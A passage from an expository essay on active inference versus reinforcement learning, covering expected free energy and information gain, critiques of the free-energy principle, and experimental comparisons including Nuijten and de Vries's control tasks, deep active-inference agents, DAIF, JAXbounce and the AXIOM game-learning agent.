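A small example shows what the information term can do. An agent stands between two closed boxes. A prize worth a reward of 1 is equally likely to be in the left or the right box. The agent can choose only once, and the boxes stay closed until the episode ends. Before choosing, it can visit a cue that shows where the prize is.

A planner that fixes its actions in advance compares lists such as "go left" and "visit the cue, then go left". No fixed list can contain the instruction "go wherever the cue points", so each list wins half the time and is worth 0.5, and the planner has no reason to visit the cue.

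Expected free energy breaks the tie in favor of the cue, because the cue removes all uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, an information gain of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The agent therefore goes to the cue, sees where the prize is, replans and wins every time.

A reward maximiser also goes to the cue, without the extra term, if its plans can depend on what it sees. It evaluates the plan "visit the cue, then go where it points" and finds that it is worth 1.

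| Planner | Value of going straight | Value of visiting the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, fixed actions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected free energy, fixed actions (−G, τ = 1, without the constant) | 0.5 | 1.19 |
| Expected reward, planned reactions | 0.5 | 1 |

Active inference therefore improves on the planner in the first row. But since the 1960s, the theory of partially observed decision problems has included planning over an agent's future beliefs as well as its future states, and this already explains why a pure reward maximiser should gather information before choosing.

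The planner with planned reactions also values information correctly, which expected free energy does only by luck. Suppose that visiting the cue means losing some reward. The visit raises the chance of winning a prize worth 1 from one half to certainty, so it is worth making if the loss is below 0.5. The active-inference agent visits the cue if the loss is below 0.69τ, where τ is the temperature. With τ = 1, it would accept a loss of 0.6 and end up with 0.4, when guessing would have earned 0.5 on average. With τ = 0.5, it would refuse a loss of 0.4 and guess instead, although visiting would have left it with 0.6. A temperature of 0.72 gives the right threshold here, but if the prize were worth 10, the right temperature would be 7.2.

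The mismatch arises because information gain measures how much an agent learns, whether or not the knowledge is useful. If the agent could see inside the box it had chosen, a plan that went straight there would also gain 0.69 nats over its whole length, but too late to act on the information. An agent that can press a button to toss a coin and see how it lands gains 0.69 nats per toss. If it also learned about the parameters of its model, it would soon have nothing more to learn about them, since it would know that the coin was fair, but it would still gain information about how each toss landed.

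Nuijten and colleagues tested a version of the cue problem in a T-shaped maze, where only the cue location gives informative observations. Three methods that include information gain in their objective visited the cue and chose the correct arm in all 200 episodes. Two methods without it never visited the cue and chose the correct arm about half the time. One of these maximised expected reward, but it let later actions depend only on the agent's position, not on what the cue would reveal. The comparison did not include a reward maximiser that could plan to use what it would learn, so the result confirms an advantage only over one that could not.

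Tests in a second maze, where actions could have random results, showed that an information term does not fully make up for fixed plans. The standard method, which scores each list of actions by its expected free energy, went to the cue in only 66% of episodes. It did not account for its ability to adapt afterwards, so it often took a smaller, safe reward instead. Two active-inference methods that plan how to react to what happens went to the cue in every episode.

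Da Costa, Friston and their co-authors had proved something similar in 2020. They studied when active inference is Bellman optimal, meaning that no other policy would collect more reward on average from any state. They assumed that the agent already knows the environment's dynamics and rewards, and that its preferences are concentrated on the most rewarding outcomes, which corresponds to a temperature close to zero. Under these assumptions, the standard scheme can produce optimal actions when planning one step ahead, but not further. A newer scheme, sophisticated inference, can do so over any finite number of steps. It recursively works out what the agent would believe and do next after each possible observation.

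Da Costa and colleagues thus show that active inference can match an optimal reward maximiser if it plans in the same way. By definition, nothing can earn more reward than that maximiser, so there is room for improvement only on problems where the optimal calculation is infeasible. An exact planner has to consider every possible observation at every step and its best response to each, so the number of branches grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Using an information term takes much less computation. It also helps when the goal is further away than the agent can plan. All the plans the agent can simulate then have the same expected reward and can be distinguished only by information gain, which is why the agent in Nuijten and de Vries failed on three of four control problems without the information term.

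This is a good reason to use an information term, but reinforcement learners can use one too. An agent like VIME, which adds an information bonus to its reward, would visit the cue for the same reason as an active-inference agent. Compared with such an agent, active inference offers a common unit for the reward and information terms and a more unified account of where they come from.

### Control as inference

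Reinforcement learning has its own method for treating the choice of actions as an inference problem, called control as inference. It adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to the model for each step, indicating whether the agent acted optimally. The probability of "yes" is proportional to exp(R), where R is the reward at that step. The agent assumes that it acted optimally at every step and uses Bayes' rule to infer which actions it probably took.

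Control as inference closely resembles active inference. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) finds that they differ mainly in where they encode the goal. Control as inference leaves the model of the world unchanged and adds the goal through an extra variable, while active inference builds the goal into the model as a bias towards preferred observations. Since exp(R), the exponential of the reward, appears in both, an engineer can translate one kind of goal into the other.

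Simple versions of control as inference make an agent too optimistic about luck, because they assume that it will succeed. Suppose one action gives a sure reward of 0.55, and another gives 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin. The sure reward is higher than the gamble's expected reward of 0.5, but the agent chooses by comparing the averages of exp(R), which are 1.73 for the sure reward and 1.86 for the gamble. It therefore chooses the gamble, because assuming success makes a winning toss seem more likely than it is.

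*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) shows that the common kinds of inference all solve the same variational problem with different weights on its entropy terms, and that planning corresponds to another set of weights. The kinds of inference that earlier researchers used for planning are adequate only when the environment has little randomness.

De Vries's group at Eindhoven then placed active inference in the same scheme. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026), Nuijten, Lukashchuk and two colleagues start from the variational free energy of a model that includes preferences, and list what one has to add to it, summed over time steps, to get each method. Here a is the action and θ stands for the unknown parameters:

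| What the agent minimises or maximises | Terms added to the free energy |
|---|---|
| Plain inference, optimistic about luck | None |
| Expected reward | H(a_t \| s_{t−1}) |
| Risk | H(a_t \| s_{t−1}) − H(s_t \| s_{t−1}, a_t) |
| Full expected free energy | H(a_t \| s_{t−1}) − H(s_t \| s_{t−1}, a_t) + 2H(o_t \| s_t, θ) − H(o_t \| s_t) |

With a preference proportional to exp(R), the first correction alone turns optimistic inference into proper reward maximisation. The remaining terms penalise ambiguity and favour plans from which the agent would learn. The model of the world and the preference are the same in every row. Only the last few entropies are distinctive to active inference, and a researcher can remove them one at a time to see what each contributes.

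This derivation is the most useful of the formal results for settling the dispute. If a reward maximiser and an active-inference agent differ by three terms in one formula, a fair experiment can hold everything else fixed. The derivation also lets engineers plan with existing variational inference software instead of a special search procedure.

### Whether the principle requires the information term

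Friston and colleagues have usually justified expected free energy by a consistency argument. They argue that everything about an organism must minimise free energy, including how it selects plans, so it must expect to select plans that minimise free energy in the future. Since it has not seen the future, it has to use the expected value of free energy.

Millidge and colleagues accepted the premise and checked the last step. They took the ordinary variational free energy, moved it to a future time and averaged over the observations that the agent expects. They called the result the free energy of the future:

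FEF(π) = E_q[ln q(s|o) − ln p̃(o,s)]

It differs from G in one place. Where G has the forecast q(s|π), this formula has q(s|o), what the agent will believe after the observation. The change removes the reward for exploring, since

G(π) = FEF(π) − information gain

FEF gives the agent no bonus for seeking information under either of two readings. Splitting it into accuracy and complexity, as with ordinary free energy, makes information gain appear as a cost, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that the agent would try to reach its goals while exploring as little as possible. If we instead use the biased model p̃(o)q(s|o) from earlier in this section, the beliefs cancel and only the preference part is left, so the agent with the two boxes would be indifferent to the cue.

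Ordinary free energy is useful because it can never be lower than surprise, and the free energy of the future likewise can never be lower than expected surprise. Expected free energy, G, is normally lower than expected surprise, and the gap widens the more an agent expects to learn. Minimising G is therefore a strange way to minimise surprise. Millidge and colleagues stress that this does not make the information term less useful. They propose another score that keeps the term and measures the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires. Having several candidate scores makes it harder to claim that the free-energy principle picks out one of them.

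Nuijten and colleagues at Eindhoven partly answered this in 2026. They showed that an agent can minimise expected free energy by minimising ordinary variational free energy, provided its model contains additional "epistemic priors". These priors make a plan more probable in advance if it would lead to varied states, clear observations or new knowledge about parameters. Planning and perception then use the same kind of calculation, as the principle's supporters had hoped.

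The Eindhoven group chose its epistemic priors so that the derivation would yield expected free energy. These priors are unusual because they depend on the agent's current beliefs. Different priors would have produced a different agent, and one that placed no value on information would satisfy the free-energy principle equally well. The group's later work found that, to choose policies properly, an agent needs both the epistemic priors and the correction from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the priors to three groups of parameters and repeats that requirement. The Eindhoven result is good engineering mathematics that explains how to build an information-seeking planner out of variational inference, but it leaves open why anyone should want those priors.

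### The argument over tautology

The claim that everything that persists must minimise free energy cannot favour one algorithm over another. Byrnes illustrates this by testing whether the principle implies that organisms do X. If we can think of a very simple thing that keeps itself intact without doing X, the principle does not imply X. Information seeking fails this test, because a simple organism in a perfectly uniform environment could survive without looking for information, and the principle would still be true of it.

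In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes also imagines a lizard whose brain runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm with a reward that depends on temperature. The lizard moves to warm spots when it is cold and to cool spots when it is hot. As with the thermostat, Byrnes sees no benefit in redescribing the lizard as "predicting" a constant temperature, and reports that people who work on reinforcement learning almost never find such redescriptions helpful.

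In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Roman Leventov argues that assuming the lizard uses reinforcement learning is no more "normal" than assuming it uses active inference, because nobody has looked inside it, and that finding out which predicts the animal better is ordinary scientific work. Leventov also gives a reason to prefer active inference as a general theory of agents. When an agent's internal dynamics are precise and its observations have no random fluctuations, ambiguity disappears, and active inference becomes a standard form of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied actions. Leventov holds that active inference cannot be obtained as a special case of reinforcement learning.

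The first of these points is right, but an experiment on the lizard would test only active inference, because the free-energy principle holds whichever algorithm the lizard runs. Leventov largely accepts this and regards active inference as "merely inspired by" the principle, not derived from it. Leventov also agrees that much of the literature glosses over the step from the principle to active inference.

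The point about generality is less convincing. Information gain depends on an agent's beliefs, so one cannot write it as an ordinary reward for being in some state of the world. But one can treat the agent's beliefs as part of its state and reward it for changing them, which is roughly what VIME does. Reinforcement learning can then reproduce expected free energy, so each framework contains the other. Even if active inference were more general, engineers do not usually prefer a more general method unless they need the extra generality.

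Millidge's *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) gives a better defence of unfalsifiable principles. Millidge invents a "Principle of Prime Action", according to which particles move so that a certain quantity is always a prime number. With enough ingenuity, one could fit either this principle or the real principle of least action to any observed motion. Physicists have good reason to prefer least action because it gives simple descriptions of simple systems. By this standard, the free-energy principle would be worth using if it made good agents simpler to describe. The formula for expected free energy is fairly compact, but Millidge's work with Tschantz and Buckley shows that it does not follow from the principle alone.

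Byrnes also argues that changing one's predictions to match the world and changing the world to match one's predictions must be different algorithms. After a failed prediction, the agent sees what really happened, but after a failed action, nothing shows it what it should have done instead. This is a fair criticism of the slogan that perception and action are the same process. It applies less to actual active-inference agents, which normally use variational free energy for perception and a different score for planning. An agent with a good world model can also simulate what another action would have done. Leventov replies that it is useful to study the two processes together even if a brain implements them separately, which is true but is not a reason for engineers to merge them.

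### Problems in the physics

Some critics doubt that the principle is even a tautology. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) examined the argument from physics that a system with a Markov blanket will look as if it infers the state of its surroundings. They found that different papers define the blanket in ways that are not equivalent, and that important steps in rewriting the equations of motion need unstated assumptions. They also showed by counterexample that the original central lemma is false as written. Where the lemma does hold, the system's supposed beliefs must match the true long-run probabilities of the outside world given the blanket, and they argue that Friston had not justified this enough to speak of Bayesian inference.

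These objections conflict with the complaint that the principle is trivially true, at least if both concern the same version of it, because a tautology cannot have a counterexample. Supporters have since revised the mathematics, and critics who call the principle empty generally mean the revised versions. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai say their results do not rule out that the general ideas are worth pursuing.

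*How Particular is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?*, a later critique by Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, examined linear systems, which are simple enough to analyse in detail. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) replied in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* that the critique's results were accurate but did not undermine the principle. Millidge and Tschantz also helped build active-inference agents, so a researcher can evidently doubt the physics and still find the algorithms worth trying.

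The designer of an artificial agent explicitly writes down its generative model, beliefs and preferences. The agent performs approximate Bayesian inference because someone programmed it to, and it would still do so if every theorem about Markov blankets were false. The physics behind the free-energy principle matters to claims about bacteria or brains, where no designer can say what the internal states represent, but it doesn't affect whether an agent that scores its plans by expected free energy finds the prize sooner than one that uses reward and a well-chosen exploration bonus.

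## Tests of active-inference agents against reinforcement learning

Few experiments compare active inference with reinforcement learning while holding everything else equal. In the most careful one, from November 2026, information gain was essential on three small control tasks with rare rewards, and an agent that used it beat several reinforcement learners. A reinforcement learner with the same model and a similar bonus for information gain might have done equally well, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from active inference. In an earlier comparison, a common version of expected free energy made an agent avoid information. The method with the best results on larger tasks has no explicit information term.

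### The first deep agents

Researchers began building active-inference agents out of deep neural networks around 2018. Most of them simplified the theory, and they often gave up the part that distinguishes it from maximising reward. Nuijten and de Vries describe the main variants:

- Kai Ueltzhöffer (2018) trained a policy network on the free energy of past observations, without using expected free energy.
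- Alexander Tschantz and colleagues (2020) used reward as the preference and dropped the information terms whenever there was a reward. In a second paper that year, they kept the information gain about the agent's model, but in a related score called the free energy of the expected future.
- Zafeirios Fountas and colleagues (2020) also used reward as the preference. Their agent chose among a few discrete actions by searching a tree of possible futures.
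- Mazzaglia and colleagues (2021) used a picture of the goal as the preference and left out information gain.

In *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2024), Champion, Grześ and colleagues reviewed the active-inference agents whose code was public. They considered Fountas's agent the most complete, but could not reproduce its results in one of its two test environments. Millidge's 2020 agent was supposed to seek information about hidden states, but its code contained no hidden states, so the reviewers could not tell how it computed that information.

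These agents showed that active inference could work with deep networks, but they persuaded few people in reinforcement learning to adopt it. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Active Inference*, write that such efforts have "largely rederived familiar information-theoretic exploration heuristics" and that active inference has yet to bring major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning methods. Their paper tries to supply those gains, so they are not hostile critics.

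### An information term that discouraged learning

Champion and colleagues also built their own agent, one component at a time, to find out which parts mattered. They started with a variational autoencoder, added a network that predicts the next hidden state, and finally added a critic, a network that estimates how good each action is. They trained one version of the critic on reward alone and another on expected free energy, keeping the two agents otherwise identical.

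The task, dSprites, shows the agent a picture of a square, an ellipse or a heart, which the agent can move up, down, left or right. The agent should move squares to the bottom-left corner and the other shapes to the bottom-right. When the shape crosses the bottom edge, the reward depends on how close the shape is to the correct corner, and is zero in the middle. If the shape has not crossed the edge after 50 actions, the agent gets a reward of −1.

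After 500,000 training steps, the reward maximiser scored 0.99 and the active-inference agent scored −0.02. The reward maximiser also beat three standard reinforcement learners, DQN, A2C and PPO, as long as it sometimes took random actions to explore. The active-inference agent had learned to press "down" almost every time, and it failed under all three methods tested for choosing actions.

The information term was responsible. With s for the hidden state, o for the next image and π for the plan, the agent minimised approximately

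score = D(q(s|π) ‖ q(s|o)) − reward

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's forecast from its belief after seeing the image. Proper expected free energy subtracts the information gain, D(q(s|o) ‖ q(s|π)), averaged over possible observations. This version reverses the order of the two beliefs and adds the divergence, so it penalizes the agent whenever an observation changes its beliefs.

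In the example of the machine with the warning lamp, the agent should get a bonus of 0.25 nats for checking the lamp. The faulty version instead gives it an average penalty of 0.31 nats. It also makes the penalty for opening the casing infinite, because the forecast gives some probability to a state that the agent then rules out.

An agent that selects actions to make its predictions accurate benefits from repeating one action until it can predict the result. "Down" is the best action to repeat because it earns zero on average, whereas repeating any other action never takes the agent to the bottom edge and earns −1. In a 2023 version of the paper, Champion and colleagues found that the agent's network predicted the effect of "down" with high confidence and the effects of the other actions with low confidence, as expected if the agent had rarely tried them.

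Champion and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They trained an agent on reward alone for 200,000 steps and then added 1% of the information term, which sharply reduced its reward. They also multiplied the reward by 1,000, which makes the information term almost irrelevant, and gave both agents a larger critic. The active-inference agent then scored 0.94 and the reward maximiser 1.00.

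This is good evidence against one formula, which Champion and colleagues derived from a 2019 paper by Thomas Parr and Friston by substituting a network's estimate for the exact posterior. It is weak evidence against active inference in general, since Fountas's agent solved dSprites with a different score. But the mistake wasn't obscure, because Champion and colleagues say the 2019 formulation had become the usual one in deep active inference. The theory's users were left unsure how to calculate expected free energy, the term that is supposed to make exploration automatic. In the 2023 version of their paper, Champion and colleagues tried five definitions of it, and none solved the task. They also showed that even the exact formula can go wrong if the agent updates its beliefs from a prior that does not match its own forecast.

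### An agent that explores with a learned model

Nuijten and de Vries set out to test expected free energy with all its terms, in an agent that learns its model of the environment from scratch. The agent plans each action by simulating the future, without a policy network or a critic.

To value information, the agent must know what it doesn't know, which ordinary neural networks estimate poorly. Nuijten and de Vries therefore made only the last layer of each network Bayesian. The earlier layers turn the current state and action into a list of 32 features, φ. The last layer multiplies these features by weights to predict the next state, and the agent keeps a probability distribution over those weights. The information that one step would give about them then has an exact formula:

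information gain = (d/2) ln(1 + φᵀSφ)

Here d is the number of state dimensions, and S is a matrix that summarises the data so far. The quantity φᵀSφ is large for combinations of features that the agent has rarely met, and shrinks as the agent collects examples of them. On the pendulum task, where d is 3, a step with φᵀSφ = 1 is worth 1.04 nats, which falls to 0.14 once experience has reduced φᵀSφ to 0.1. A similar term covers the weights that turn states into predicted observations.

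The agent plans 40 steps ahead. It simulates 16 possible futures, each with a different set of weights drawn from its beliefs, and calculates how changing the planned actions would change the score. It improves the plan in ten small gradient-descent steps of this kind, then takes the first action and plans again. This method lets the agent choose forces of any size, whereas many earlier active-inference agents had to pick from a short list of actions.

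The four tasks are standard ones:

- **Pendulum:** swing a pendulum up and balance it.
- **Mountain car:** drive a weak car out of a valley by rocking back and forth.
- **Acrobot:** swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line.
- **Cart-pole:** swing up a pole attached to a cart and balance it.

All four have sparse rewards. The reward is constant almost everywhere and rises only near the goal, so an agent that hasn't found the goal can't use the reward to locate it.

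Nuijten and de Vries compared their agent with three reinforcement learners. PETS trains several networks to predict the environment, samples many sequences of actions and takes the first action of the best sequence. MBPO also learns a model, but uses it to generate short imaginary experiences for training a policy. SAC learns a policy directly from real experience, with a bonus for varied actions. Nuijten and de Vries also gave PETS a bonus for exploring situations where its networks' predictions differ, and used the best of four bonus weights for each task.

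Each method had ten runs with different random seeds, and each run lasted ten episodes, or 3,000 to 5,000 steps in total. The table gives the percentage of the tenth episode that each agent spent in the goal region.

| Task | Full agent | Without information gain | PETS | PETS with bonus | MBPO | SAC | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 23 | 0 | 3 |
| Mountain car | 38 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 21 | 0 | 32 |
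| Acrobot | 21 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Cart-pole | 89 | 89 | 42 | 42 | 30 | 8 | 5 |

The full agent had the highest score on three tasks and tied with its reduced version on the cart-pole. It also learned quickly, keeping the pendulum upright for more than half of an episode after 1,500 steps. When Nuijten and de Vries ran it for 100 episodes, it kept what it had learned and improved slightly.

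The mountain car result means little. The task usually ends when the car reaches the goal, but here it continued, and a car that rolls over the hilltop comes to rest inside the goal region. An agent that acts at random therefore spends 32% of its time there. The full agent scored 66% in its second episode but less in its tenth, because it preferred a point on the slope just below the hilltop and kept trying to stop there.

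### How much of the result is due to active inference

The column without information gain gives the cleanest comparison in the experiment, because that agent has the same model and planner as the full agent but maximises only expected reward. On three tasks, it did worse than random actions because the goal lay beyond the 40 steps it could plan and it stayed near its starting point. On the acrobot, it visited 0.2% of the possible states, compared with 17% for the full agent.

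The information term behaved as the theory predicts. After one episode on the pendulum, the expected information gain was 0.105 nats for a typical unvisited state and 0.038 for a typical visited one. The agent went to the unvisited states, where the pendulum moves fast, and so learned how to swing it up. By the tenth episode, the expected gain was only about 0.03 nats per step, and the preference term determined the plan.

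But on the cart-pole, the information term contributed nothing. Random actions swing the light pole through the upright position in half of all episodes, so the agent finds the goal without looking for it. Without the information term, the agent scored 89% and PETS 42%, so its advantage over PETS on this task must come from the model, the planner or the training schedule. Those differences could also account for part of the lead on the other tasks. The active-inference agent retrained its networks every 100 steps, while PETS retrained after each episode of 300 to 500 steps, as it normally does. The active-inference agent also planned 40 steps ahead, compared with 25 for PETS.

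Nuijten and de Vries also ran the pendulum and cart-pole with dense rewards, which increase steadily towards the goal. The agent without information gain succeeded in all 20 runs, the full agent in 19 and PETS in 13, though the differences between PETS and the full agent on each task were small enough to be due to chance. Information gain therefore helps when rewards are sparse, but engineers who can design a helpful reward may not need it.

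Such a remedy would be useful because sparse rewards are common, but it isn't exclusive to active inference. In this agent's model, observations are equally noisy in every state, so ambiguity is the same for every plan and doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. The agent therefore ranks plans by expected reward plus a bonus for information about its model. VIME already used such a bonus in 2016. A researcher could reasonably describe the new agent as model-based reinforcement learning with a well-made exploration bonus.

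Active inference does add its common unit for reward and information, and with it one setting worked on all four tasks. On the three tasks where Nuijten and de Vries varied the information term, the agent succeeded in every run when the term was set from a tenth of its normal strength to full strength. At ten times normal strength, the agent kept exploring in some runs instead of holding the goal, and only two of six runs succeeded on the cart-pole. By contrast, the best weight for the bonus in PETS was 10 on the pendulum, 1 on the mountain car, 0.1 on the acrobot and 0 on the cart-pole.

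This is the best evidence so far that the common unit has practical value. It would be stronger if the four tasks did not all use the same reward formula, which makes it less surprising that one setting suited them all. Nuijten and de Vries also acknowledge that the comparison with PETS is indirect, since the two methods differ in more than the bonus. A better test would have given their own model and planner the disagreement bonus from PETS, but they did not run it.

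### Other limits of the experiment

In the November experiment, Nuijten and de Vries wrote a reward function and converted it into the agent's preference, so the agent did not have to learn its preference. PETS and MBPO received the same function, which was fair to the baselines. But the experiment doesn't support de Vries's earlier argument, from March 2026, that active inference avoids the separate step of designing a reward.

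Nuijten and de Vries also reduced the networks in PETS from three layers of 500 units to three of 64, to match their own agent. This makes sense for comparing planning methods with models of equal size, but it is less suitable for testing whether the new agent beats PETS at its best. They did not report results for full-size PETS. MBPO kept its published networks. They included SAC only as a reference point, acknowledging that it had little chance of performing well in so few steps.

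Nuijten and de Vries also did not test against PILCO, though they describe it in their background section. PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen introduced in 2011, learns a model with a different statistical method and is known for needing very little data on small problems, including the cart-pole swing-up.

The researchers changed their main measure after seeing the results. Before the runs, they had planned to count successes, defined as keeping the pendulum or pole upright for at least 80% of the last 100 steps, or reaching the goal once in the other two tasks. But random actions passed the acrobot test in most episodes, so they measured time in the goal region instead. Changing a measure afterwards can let researchers choose one that favors their method, but here they gave a good reason and published both sets of results.

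By the original count, the full agent succeeded in all ten runs on every task. PETS with the bonus succeeded in three on the pendulum, six on the mountain car, nine on the acrobot and three on the cart-pole. After ten extra runs on two tasks, the full agent had 20 successes on each, while PETS with the bonus had 10 on the mountain car and 18 on the acrobot. The mountain car difference became statistically significant, but the acrobot difference was not. The lead over a reinforcement learner with a tuned bonus therefore depends partly on how it is measured.

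Nuijten and de Vries also tried a cart-pole with walls close to the cart. Every method, including theirs, failed in all six runs. Their model assumes that motion is smooth, but a cart stops suddenly when it hits a wall. Collisions made up 18% of the data but 62% of the error in predicting the cart's speed. Exploring more would not have fixed this, because the model could not represent sudden stops.

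### Larger tasks without an information term

Akgül and colleagues used a different approach and got results on much harder tasks. Their method, DAIF, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, builds on distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent predicts the whole range of total rewards it might receive, not just the average.

They tested it on 19 simulated control tasks. Seven involve soft robots that climb, throw or catch, and seven involve running and walking robots. In the other five, the agent sees only camera images. The baselines were DSAC (another distributional method), DRND (which rewards exploration) and DrQ-v2 (which is designed for images). They also built an ablation called DTD3, which is meant to be the same algorithm without the contribution from active inference.

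The table shows each method's average rank by final score, where 1 is best. The first two groups had ten runs per task, and the third had five.

| Tasks | DAIF | DTD3 | DSAC | DRND | DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robots | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 | – |
| Walking and running robots | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 | – |
| Control from images | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

DAIF also ranked first in all three groups for sample efficiency. Its largest gains were on difficult tasks. For example, a simulated running dog scored 382 with DAIF and 260 with DTD3, and a soft robot climbing steps scored 8.4 against 5.1. DAIF showed no gain on some easier tasks, and DrQ-v2 did better at making a simulated cheetah run using image input. Akgül and colleagues also compared DAIF with published scores for DreamerV3 on the five image tasks. After a million steps, DAIF was ahead on three and slightly behind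 on two. DAIF took about 12% more computing time than comparable distributional methods.

These results are competitive on benchmarks that reinforcement-learning researchers use, so they count against the claim that nothing competitive has come from active inference. What active inference contributed to them is less clear. Akgül and colleagues derive an objective that combines learning a model of the environment, seeking preferred outcomes and keeping actions varied, which they note is a familiar kind of model-based reinforcement learning. They then avoid learning an explicit model of the environment, and drop the reward for varied actions because adding random noise to the actions worked better.

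In practice, DAIF differs from DTD3 mainly in that its critic also learns how uncertain it is about the spread of its predictions. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that DAIF has no explicit expected free energy or separate information term, and suggest that this learned uncertainty does a similar job. They attribute the gains to the agent grouping similar situations together, which saves effort when the environment is simpler than it looks. They tested this in a grid-world where movement in two dimensions depended on a single hidden dimension. DAIF kept finding the goal as the grid grew, while a distributional learner and a model-based learner stopped finding it. In a version with nothing to simplify, DAIF did no better than the distributional learner.

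The ablation shows that the change to the critic helped. Akgül and colleagues came up with the change through active inference, but the ablation doesn't show that active inference was necessary to think of it. DAIF is best regarded as a reusable method that active inference inspired, and it provides no evidence about planning by expected free energy.

### A benchmark made for active inference

Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) argue in *JAXbounce* that existing control tasks suit reinforcement learning and do not directly test planning under uncertainty or the search for information. They built a game similar to Pong, in which a ball falls and the agent moves a bat sideways to catch it. In the easiest scenario the ball drops straight down at a fixed speed, in the next its speed is unknown, and in the hardest it also falls at an angle. Each scenario has eight levels or types of noise, and they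 ran each agent 30 times in each condition.

Kaul and colleagues mainly compared an active-inference agent with a hand-written controller that estimates where the ball will land and moves the bat there. Both use the same filter to track the ball. They report that the controller caught fewer balls as the noise grew, while the active-inference agent coped better if it could consider enough plans and look far enough ahead. A second active-inference agent worked from 32 by 32 pixel images. It caught 90%, 90% and 67% of balls in the three scenarios when the images were clean, but only 39%, 27% and 12% when 5% of the pixels were corrupted. Kaul and colleagues had deliberately trained its image network on much lighter noise, so the drop mostly reflects the network rather than the planning.

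The JAXbounce tests included no reinforcement learner, so they do not yet show which approach is better. The main runs also left out information gain, because the agents already knew how the ball and bat moved and had nothing to explore. The agents chose the plan that best matched their preference for hitting the ball, which is the same as maximising expected reward. Kaul and colleagues included information gain in a separate demonstration with an unknown amount of friction. The agent's estimate of friction moved from 0.25 to the true value of 0.35, but the researchers did not repeat the test without information gain, and an agent that was only trying to catch the ball would also have learned about friction from moving the bat.

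The agent also needs a lot of computation for such a simple game. It evaluates 300 plans of 100 steps at each of 150 moments, or 4.5 million predictions per ball. The image agent's experiments ran for three days on four graphics processors.

### What small control tasks can show

Small tasks make good ablations possible. Nuijten and de Vries could remove a single term, repeat each run ten times and map the states the agent had visited, because a pendulum's state is just an angle and a speed. Champion and colleagues could trace a failure to one divergence with the wrong sign. Both analyses would be far harder in a large system with many interacting parts.

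A small task can be a poor test of exploration. Random actions find the goal on the cart-pole and the mountain car, so a high score on either task is weak evidence that an agent seeks information well. Running a random agent before choosing the tasks or the measure of success helps avoid this problem.

Small tasks also cannot show whether the information term will stay balanced with reward in a larger model. Each observation in the November experiment consists of two to six numbers. The right balance is likely to change with the size of the model, so an agent that sees images might need a new setting for each task. It would then lose the main practical advantage that Nuijten and de Vries found. Their agent also retrains on all its past data every 100 steps, which takes longer as the data grow. They call their results a proof of concept and do not claim that the method scales.

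## AXIOM and the other results put forward by VERSES

AXIOM, an agent that learns simple arcade games from images, is the best-known evidence offered that active inference can produce competitive AI. VERSES, the company where Friston was chief scientist, released it in May 2025 and announced that it had beaten DreamerV3. AXIOM learned some of the games much faster than DreamerV3. But it scored higher on most of the games without its information-gain term, and VERSES itself attributes its success to built-in assumptions about objects that match how the games work.

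VERSES said in a 2024 blog post that its research team had decided about two years earlier to stop arguing with other scientists over the mathematics of active inference and to produce results of this kind instead. Critics had asked to see complete systems compared with deep learning on standard benchmarks, and the company agreed that this was fair. It also said that it was avoiding deep networks because agents that combined them with active inference explored well but needed as much data as other deep-learning systems. AXIOM therefore has no neural network and learns without backpropagation.

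### How AXIOM learns a game

*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele et al., 2025) describes a generative model made of four mixture models. A mixture model treats data as coming from several clusters, each with its own simple probability distribution.

- The object model groups the pixels of each image into at most 32 objects. Each pixel is five numbers, three for colour and two for position, and it goes to the object that best predicts them. AXIOM then describes each object by its position, velocity, colour and size, and by how long it has been out of sight.
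- The type model sorts objects by colour and size, so that whatever AXIOM learns about one falling apple applies to all of them.
- The motion model is a library of up to 500 simple movements, such as falling or sliding, which all objects share. Each movement is a linear rule, x_t = D x_{t−1} + b, where x is the object's description and D and b are fixed numbers for that movement.
- The interaction model has up to 5,000 clusters, each describing a kind of situation: where an object is, how fast it is moving, what type it is, what is nearest to it and which action the player took. It predicts the reward and which movement comes next.

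When a ball hits a paddle, for example, AXIOM assigns the collision to an interaction cluster that predicts the ball will switch from falling to rising.

As it plays, AXIOM creates a new cluster for any observation that has high surprise under every existing cluster. Otherwise it updates the cluster that fits best. The updates minimise variational free energy using exact formulas, so AXIOM can learn from each frame once, without storing and replaying old data. It learns a new movement from a single example and never revises it.

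Adding clusters in this way soon produces many near-duplicates, such as a separate cluster for each place where the player has missed the ball. Every 500 frames, AXIOM therefore tries merging up to 2,000 pairs of similar interaction clusters. It simulates data from its own model and keeps a merge if the evidence lower bound on those data does not fall. After enough merges, it can predict that the player will lose a point by missing the ball anywhere along the bottom of the screen. The merging adapts Bayesian model reduction, a method that Friston and colleagues developed for comparing models of brain data.

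Before each move, AXIOM considers 512 sequences of 32 actions. About half are random, and most of the rest resemble sequences that recently scored well. It simulates each sequence three times, which makes about 49,000 predicted steps per move, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest score:

score = Σ_t 0.99^t (expected reward + 0.1 × information gain)

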